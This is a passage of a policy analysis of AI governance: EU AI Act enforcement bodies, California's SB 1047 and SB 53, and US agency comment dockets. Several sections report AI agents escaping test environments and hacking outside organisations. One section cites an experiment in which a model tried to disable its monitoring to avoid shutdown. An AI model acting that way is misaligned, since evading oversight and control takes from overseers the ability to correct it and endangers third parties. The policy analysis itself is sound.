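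The Commission had announced these workshops at the start, reasoning that providers were the Code's main addressees, and had promised to share the minutes with all participants. The Act partly supports this arrangement, because it lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Engineers at these companies also know things that outsiders do not, such as how long a safety test takes. But a company in a private meeting can answer the chairs' doubts immediately, which its critics cannot do by reading the minutes afterwards.

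Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. By 1 August, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the leading Chinese developers signed.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet its duties under the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes from the AI Office's first requests for information that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the Code has become the usual measure of compliance even for companies that refused to sign it.

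### Choosing the Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set the rules for the scientific panel. The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) listed the expertise sought, which ranged from measuring training compute to loss of control, discrimination and fundamental rights.

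The Commission announced the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. More than 1,000 people had applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), whose ethicist Judith Simon was chosen. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Four others, Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, had been chairs or vice-chairs of the Code. They know the text well, but they now advise on enforcing rules they helped to write.

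During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare jobs, research funding and unpaid posts from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. People who used to work for a provider can still be members. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Members must also disclose relevant links to non-profit organisations, but the ban on employment and contracts applies only to providers.

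### What an alert can do

The panel's main formal power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a simple majority of the panel (31 votes when all 60 places are filled) must approve the alert, which must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model, request safety measures or designate the model as one with systemic risk.

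An alert does not oblige the Commission to do any of this, but panel members can prepare one on their own initiative. They have less freedom to obtain information. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the Commission to request it from a company, but needs the support of at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office may refuse. The panel may therefore have to decide whether to issue an alert based mostly on public evidence.

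As in the feed-additive cases, the experts advise and a political institution decides. But the alert gives a minority scientific view less weight than the Commission's 2000 guidelines on precaution did. Thirty members who feared a disaster could not trigger the formal procedure, though they could publish their opinion elsewhere.

### The chair and vice-chair

The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose researchers welcomed the planned AI Act in 2021. Moës comes from The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger oversight of advanced AI.

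The argument for choosing these two is that the panel exists mainly to advise on systemic risks, which they have studied for years without working for the companies concerned. Few people have both that experience and that independence. The members chose them from a group that also includes lawyers, ethicists and specialists in disinformation, and neither can issue an alert without a majority.

Critics can reply that independence from industry does not guarantee neutrality. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. A company facing an alert could argue that the vice-chair's organisation had already taken a side. The choice of chair could also affect the panel's priorities, because the Commission consults the chair when it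 assigns members to tasks. A chair who worries most about extinction might direct more effort there and less towards discrimination.

The second criticism is more serious, because a majority vote protects against a biased alert but not against neglect of a subject nobody has studied. The panel's early plans only partly support this criticism. In November, members discussed work on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but also on model evaluations, harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks", a term broad enough to include discrimination.

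### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office could begin enforcement without an alert. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, it sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, including Chinese ones, according to a Reuters interview with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

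By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

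On 9 October Virkkunen met the panel to discuss the incidents, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and the use of AI to improve AI. The experts warned that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their intended goals. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews.

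The panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk, the office also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject on 9 October, so its members may have suggested the question, though AI Office staff help run the panel and could have raised it themselves.

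The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at an Irish law firm, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Another possible argument is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

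An escaped agent can harm Europeans whether or not its developer was selling it, which favors the official's reading. But the drafters tied most duties to the sale or use of a product, and neither a code of practice nor a panel's advice can extend the Act's scope. If a company challenged a fine, the EU's courts would have to decide.

In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the two companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

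### Interests and ethics

The Commission appointed a second body, the Advisory Forum, in June 2026 to hear from people with a stake in the Act. Its 174 members (MLex, *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement*, 2026) come from industry, civil society and universities. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standards bodies (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards, but it cannot issue alerts as the panel can.

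In November the forum elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Santos Nunes, who works for a Portuguese data analytics company, represents commercial views. Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents non-commercial views and works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had objected to the Code's treatment of discrimination. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for advice. Because members openly represent interests, their biases are easier to see, and they can argue for what they want without presenting it as science. A union or a trade association would have no comparable place on the Scientific Panel.

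The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the Commission on a much wider range of subjects. On 16 November it issued a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The two groups argued that traditional safeguards are no longer enough and advised the EU, which had postponed the high-risk duties four months earlier, not to weaken its existing laws. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that develop it, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents.

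The statement's advice on pace is a moderate form of precaution. Low-risk applications could proceed faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight. This approach considers how reversible a mistake would be, which the Act's compute threshold does not measure. Unlike an alert from the panel, the statement concerns general policy and has no legal consequences for any particular model.

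### Thirty-six people

The AI Office has few people to act on this advice. Days before its enforcement powers took effect, the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. McNeil reported on 31 July that the whole office was adding 38 people. In late September, the *New York Times* put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These figures may cover different teams and overlap, so they do not show that the enforcement staff has doubled.

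Eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise the number of AI Act officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of their letter. Axel Voss, who had once wanted Parliament to narrow the Act's definition of AI, also complained that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

The Commission has hired outside specialists to fill some of the gaps. One of them, METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, is helping officials recognise signs that a model might evade human oversight (The Irish Times (2026)). Hjalmar Wijk, a member of the Scientific Panel, has worked at METR. The panel's rules address such overlaps by requiring the Commission, when it appoints a member to evaluate a model, to check for a conflict with that member's other tasks and reassign them if necessary.

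## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two California bills to regulate the most capable AI models. He worked on the first, SB 1047, in 2024 with campaign groups that feared an AI catastrophe, and it would have required developers to guard against one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three scholars to report on how the state should regulate AI. Wiener based much of the second bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

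The two California bills had the same author and went to the same governor, so they allow a useful comparison between two ways of using experts. The comparison is imperfect because AI models improved a great deal in the year between the bills and SB 53 also required much less of companies.

### Drafting for models nobody had built

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that published the extinction statement in 2023; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth group. Wiener said in the sponsors' press release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, but he did not say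 who had written which parts.

The papers that legislators received featured extinction prominently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quoted the pause letter, the extinction statement, and a think tank's warning that rules would almost certainly come too late if lawmakers waited for concrete harms. The bill's opening findings were more restrained. They stated that AI without proper human control might help create weapons of mass destruction, but did not mention extinction.

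The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Wiener explained the first threshold by telling the Senate committee that the largest models at the time had probably used about 10^25 operations, and that safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. He therefore thought it prudent to start testing when models became about ten times larger. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used the 10^26 figure.

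California's threshold was ten times the EU's and would have left out Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above the EU's.

The cost test protected small companies, but it also made the bill's coverage depend on the price of computing. If a developer rents chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $139 million and the bill would apply, but at $1.40 it would cost about $97 million and the bill would not cover the equally capable model. An Assembly committee noticed this problem and left it for a later legislature to fix.

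SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

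The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Legislators also needed a definition of artificial intelligence. The Senate committee worked with Wiener and other stakeholders to combine wording from the OECD, which the EU had also used, with wording from the US standards agency NIST. They spent much less effort on the definition than the EU had. The exact meaning of "infer" in it mattered little, because the compute and cost tests already excluded tax calculators and credit scores.

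### Duties, shutdown and liability

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

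Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess under SB 1047 whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling such harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

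These rules went beyond the weak version of the precautionary principle, since they could keep a model off the market before it had harmed anyone. They stopped short of licensing, because developers judged the risk themselves and did not need the state's permission.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Even before any harm occurred, the attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

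The bill would also have given experts a formal role on a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, two AI academics, and one member each from industry and the open-source community. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but only with the board's approval. The EU's Scientific Panel has no comparable power over the EU's compute threshold.

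### Objections that changed the bill

The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. In June 2024, Assembly staff proposed a long list of changes and explained them in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

An early version of SB 1047 allowed developers to exempt a model from most duties by certifying, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model would now have to assess its risks.

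The Chamber had more success with the shutdown requirement. Open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, feared they would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. The committee limited the requirement to models the developer controls.

The hardest technical problem was fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further. A company that fine-tuned another developer's model would take over responsibility for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that made the original a covered model. Committee staff tested this threshold by comparing the amounts of text used in training and fine-tuning. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour, so the original training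 had used about 65 million times as much text. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous long before the law held them responsible for it. The committee had no better number to propose, so it let a state agency revise the thresholds from 2027.

The staff knew the leaked figures might be wrong, but OpenAI had not published its own, and the industry kept secret the numbers legislators needed to set thresholds.

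### What Anthropic asked for

In July, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It agreed that catastrophic risks were serious and that companies lacked sufficient incentives to manage them. But it argued that safety methods still required original research, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. Its own staff had spent months writing a safety policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

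Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but they could decide what it contained. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider how good the protocol had been.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging whether it took "reasonable care" | Accepted |
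| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly accepted: the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Accepted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Rejected |
| Extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days | Rejected |
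| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | Rejected |
| Delete "other grave harms" from the definition of critical harm | Rejected |

Legislators amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text "halfway" between its own proposal and the original bill, and judged that the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The clause on reasonable care is good evidence of the company's influence because it closely follows the July letter. The removal of the Frontier Model Division from the bill is weaker evidence, since many others had also objected to the division.

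Anthropic knew more about safety testing than most legislators, but it was also one of the companies the bill would have regulated. Its argument for deterrence is reasonable for accidents that a company can pay for. The argument is weaker for the disasters that motivated the bill, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Experts on both sides

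The sponsors said the bill's supporters included more than 70 academic researchers and 120 employees of leading AI companies. Among the supporters were the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Supporters argued that the companies themselves acknowledged serious and growing risks, and that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary promises. In an open letter that the Assembly committee quoted at length, current and former employees wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

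Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the critics. Li argued in *Fortune* that August that the bill would harm academic researchers, small companies and open-source developers without addressing problems such as bias and deepfakes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks with Hinton and Bengio, who both supported the bill.

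Investors and some members of Congress objected too. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the Assembly's speaker that welcomed the August amendments but still cited "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

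The Chamber of Commerce made the best technical argument against SB 1047. It said that a compute threshold would soon become obsolete and that some small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Supporters could answer the first point, because the state could update the threshold. They could not fully answer the second, but a law that covers only some dangerous models can still be worth having.

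Much of the disagreement was about questions on which computer scientists have no special authority, such as whether legal liability would discourage companies from publishing open models and how much innovation is worth giving up for a lower risk of disaster.

### The veto

The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model.

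France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument against the EU's rules for foundation models. The argument has a weakness when applied to catastrophic risks, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of which customers its developer sells it to.

Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that California might have to act without Congress. But he said any such law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not say how much evidence would be enough, or which part of the bill lacked it.

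Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that SB 1047 had no empirical basis, and complained that Governor Newsom's office had not raised its criticisms while he could still amend the bill. He also thought Newsom contradicted himself in the veto message by saying that the bill went both too far and not far enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's statement that companies must adopt safety protocols, since that was the bill's main requirement.

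Newsom's position was more consistent than that, because a bill can cover the wrong models and also burden the ones it covers, and SB 1047 required much more than protocols. Wiener's reply on evidence was incomplete. The support of eminent scientists shows that they took the danger seriously, but it does not measure the danger. Wiener did have test results that showed warning signs, but he was extrapolating from them to models that did not exist, and the committee papers relied heavily on open letters. Newsom's demand was also hard to meet, because the developers had the best evidence and no law required them to share it.

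### The governor's working group

That September, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to recommend guardrails that would "minimize material risks" from generative AI. Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court, heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Chayes is a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. About twenty other scholars, mostly from Stanford and Berkeley, helped them. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out principles and took no position on any particular bill.

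Li had opposed SB 1047, but the group also sought advice from the bill's supporters, including Bengio and Lessig, who were among the outside experts who reviewed the group's draft. Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, who now sit on the EU's Scientific Panel with Bengio, also reviewed it. The group heard from both camps, but its choice of reviewers also shows how small the circle of advisers is. It took most of its account of AI's risks from an international scientific report that Bengio had led, so his review was not an independent check on that part.

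The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, businesses and civil society organisations each sent at least a quarter of them. Some commenters thought it was unfair to compare AI companies, many of which publish safety policies, with tobacco and oil companies. Others said the group had neglected cases in which regulation failed. Commenters disagreed about compute thresholds, though all accepted that these had serious flaws.

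In its final report of 17 June, the group summarised the comments without naming anyone, so readers usually cannot tell whose objection led to which change. In revising the report, the group strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on compute, advised the state to define reportable incidents narrowly at first, and added new evidence of danger.

### What the group counted as evidence

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the group replied that such evidence need not come from harm that has already happened. It wrote that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. Legislators could learn from simulations and red-teaming as well as from history.

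The group found that evidence about biological weapons and loss of control had grown since its draft report. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. In an experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 information suggesting that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. The group considered such laboratory results a warning that later models might be hard to test and control, though it did not think they showed immediate danger.

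This is better evidence than the open letters in the SB 1047 papers, because other researchers can repeat the tests and dispute the results. It is still indirect, since a model that disables its monitoring in a contrived test may not do so elsewhere. The nuclear comparison also makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are. Physicists understood fission well enough to calculate the size of an explosion before they built a bomb, but no comparable theory predicts when an AI system will escape human control.

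The group's case for transparency depended less on such predictions. It cited an index that scored 14 large developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for their efforts to reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The group argued that requiring companies to disclose more would give legislators better evidence for deciding whether to adopt stricter rules or leave the industry alone. It also argued that disclosure costs relatively little because companies already produce much of the information.

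### The historical cases

The group used history to argue that early choices are hard to reverse, that companies may hide what they know, and that good rules need not hold back an industry.

The internet illustrates the first claim. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about computer crime by the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread out of his control and infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses persisted because so much had come to depend on the original design.

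The case shows that early technical choices can last for decades. It is poor evidence that early legislation would have improved those choices, since the group did not identify a rule that would have made the internet secure without losing the openness that made it useful. Its cost estimate is also confused. The report says that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", then puts consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. A badly chosen legal threshold can also become hard to remove, so path dependence is a reason for caution as well as speed.

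Tobacco is a stronger case for openness. By the 1950s, outside scientists had published good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Federal law first required a mild warning on packets in 1966, and the companies did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998. Secrecy was only part of the problem, since the crucial findings were already public. The group rightly concluded that disclosure is insufficient unless independent experts can check what companies say.

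The group's best example of useful prediction comes from the oil industry. In 1968, researchers warned the American Petroleum Institute that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Exxon's scientists later produced forecasts of global warming that proved 63–83% accurate, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. The example shows that models can justify action before most of the damage occurs. But climate scientists had carbon dioxide measurements and well-established physics, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent.

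The group cited seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as examples of successful regulation. Federal law required seat belts in new American cars from 1968, and they have since saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. These cases are evidence against the claim that regulation always harms an industry, but they don't support early action. Volvo had introduced the modern seat belt nine years before the rule, and AI has no safety device as simple or as well tested. The group itself says that building codes improved through "significant trial and error".

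The choice of cases is also a weakness. Readers already know that cigarettes kill and that the planet has warmed, so early warnings about them look obviously right. The group left out false alarms, such as the swine flu measures of 1976. Its cases support disclosure and independent checks fairly well, but they give less support to strict limits on a technology whose worst effects are still uncertain.

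### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed. He added transparency duties after the group published its final report, and this timing is strong evidence that the report shaped the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), also finds that the law adopts key elements of the report.

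The California Legislature's staff analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, while the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

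| | SB 1047 as passed | Advice in the 2025 report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Do not rely on compute alone; avoid general measures of company size | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or a model's own conduct | No definition | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
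| Safety plan | Published protocol, with a duty of reasonable care | Disclose safety practices and tests | Published framework that the developer must follow |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Required from developers, voluntary for users; narrow at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees who work on critical safety risks; covers some dangers that break no law |
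| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | No audits; large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Shutdown ability and limits on release | Yes | No recommendation | No |
| Updating definitions | A state agency changes the compute threshold each year | Make both the numbers and the measures easy to change | A state department recommends changes each year; the Legislature decides |
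| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | No figure | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 took its main duties from the report but did not follow its advice on thresholds. The group had warned against using compute alone. It had also warned against general measures of company size, because small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a huge company may only be experimenting with AI. Wiener kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test, which spares start-ups the heaviest duties, though revenue has little to do with danger. A developer with little revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report on it and disclose serious incidents.

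SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk derives from SB 1047. It covers a model that helps with weapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Loss of control is part of a binding definition in California, whereas the EU AI Act mentions it only in a recital. Like the EU law, SB 53 does not mention extinction.

Anthropic got several things in SB 53 that legislators had refused it a year earlier. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested, and the law does not require identity checks for cloud customers or include a catch-all category of harm. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. Other companies also wanted a lighter law, so these changes cannot all be credited to Anthropic's letter, but the matching deadline is unlikely to be a coincidence.

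### Criticism and the first year

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, the law that replaced it. People who want strong safety rules object mainly that SB 53 lets a company choose most of its own standards. Anthropic had already warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines, but BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum as $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

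The lack of audits is a more serious weakness. The governor's own advisers had concluded from the tobacco case that someone independent must check what companies disclose. Under SB 53, an outsider can compare a company's conduct with its published framework only if evidence of that conduct becomes public. Whistleblowers may provide some of that evidence, but the law does not protect contractors, who often help to test models.

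Supporters see SB 53 as a first step, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there is no federal law, though Congress could still override SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which the state's governor signed in December 2025, identifies frontier models by training compute, as SB 53 does, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

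SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first year has produced little official evidence about how well it works. The state's emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027, when the first review of the law's definitions is also due.

The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 exposed a problem with SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Companies must also report a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes and hacks another company may meet none of these criteria. SB 1047 would have covered such an escape more easily, because its definition included any unrequested autonomous behaviour that demonstrably increased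 the risk of critical harm.

The working group wanted the state to start with a narrow definition of an incident and widen it as reports came in. But companies do not have to report incidents that fall outside the definition, and those may be the best evidence for widening it. The yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers but not the definition of an incident.

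## Who supplies the evidence to US policymakers

The companies that build advanced AI know the most about it, which creates the same difficulty for federal officials as for California's legislators. Federal officials learn about AI from written comments to agencies, meetings with lobbyists, and the staff who advise members of Congress. People with an interest in the outcome can influence all three sources. Written comments leave the best public record, so researchers can study them in the most detail.

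### Comments to federal agencies

When Congress leaves the details of a statute to a federal agency, the agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final one. It may also ask for information before proposing a rule. Each proceeding has a public file, called a docket.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies. It included only proceedings that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, because this suggested officials had taken the comments seriously. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed copies from mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, most of it from individuals, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group.

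The researchers used an AI model to extract every citation. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six groups. To test the extraction, they marked about 100 comments by hand. The model found 81–90% of the marked items, depending on the type, but about a fifth of the items it returned did not match the hand-marked ones. Errors of this size could hide small differences between groups but are unlikely to explain the largest ones.

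Long comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared the groups at equal length. They estimated that a business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table applies their ratios to that figure.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles, compared with businesses | Legal sources, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many | No clear difference |
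| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

Businesses cited mainly websites, a category that includes news stories, company blogs and technical reports. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited far more law. An industry may therefore make its legal case through its association, and if so, its position is better documented than the companies' own comments suggest.

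About 56% of 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work. The researchers had expected businesses to do this most, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but found no reliable difference between the groups. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made 55% of all self-citations.

About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the commenter cited them. All groups used preprints at similar rates. But when businesses cited research by their own staff, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and the researchers treat it as a subject for further study. Universities cited their own research much more often than businesses did, but the commenters were not necessarily citing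 their own work. A law professor who cites a computer scientist at the same university counts as citing their own organisation.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

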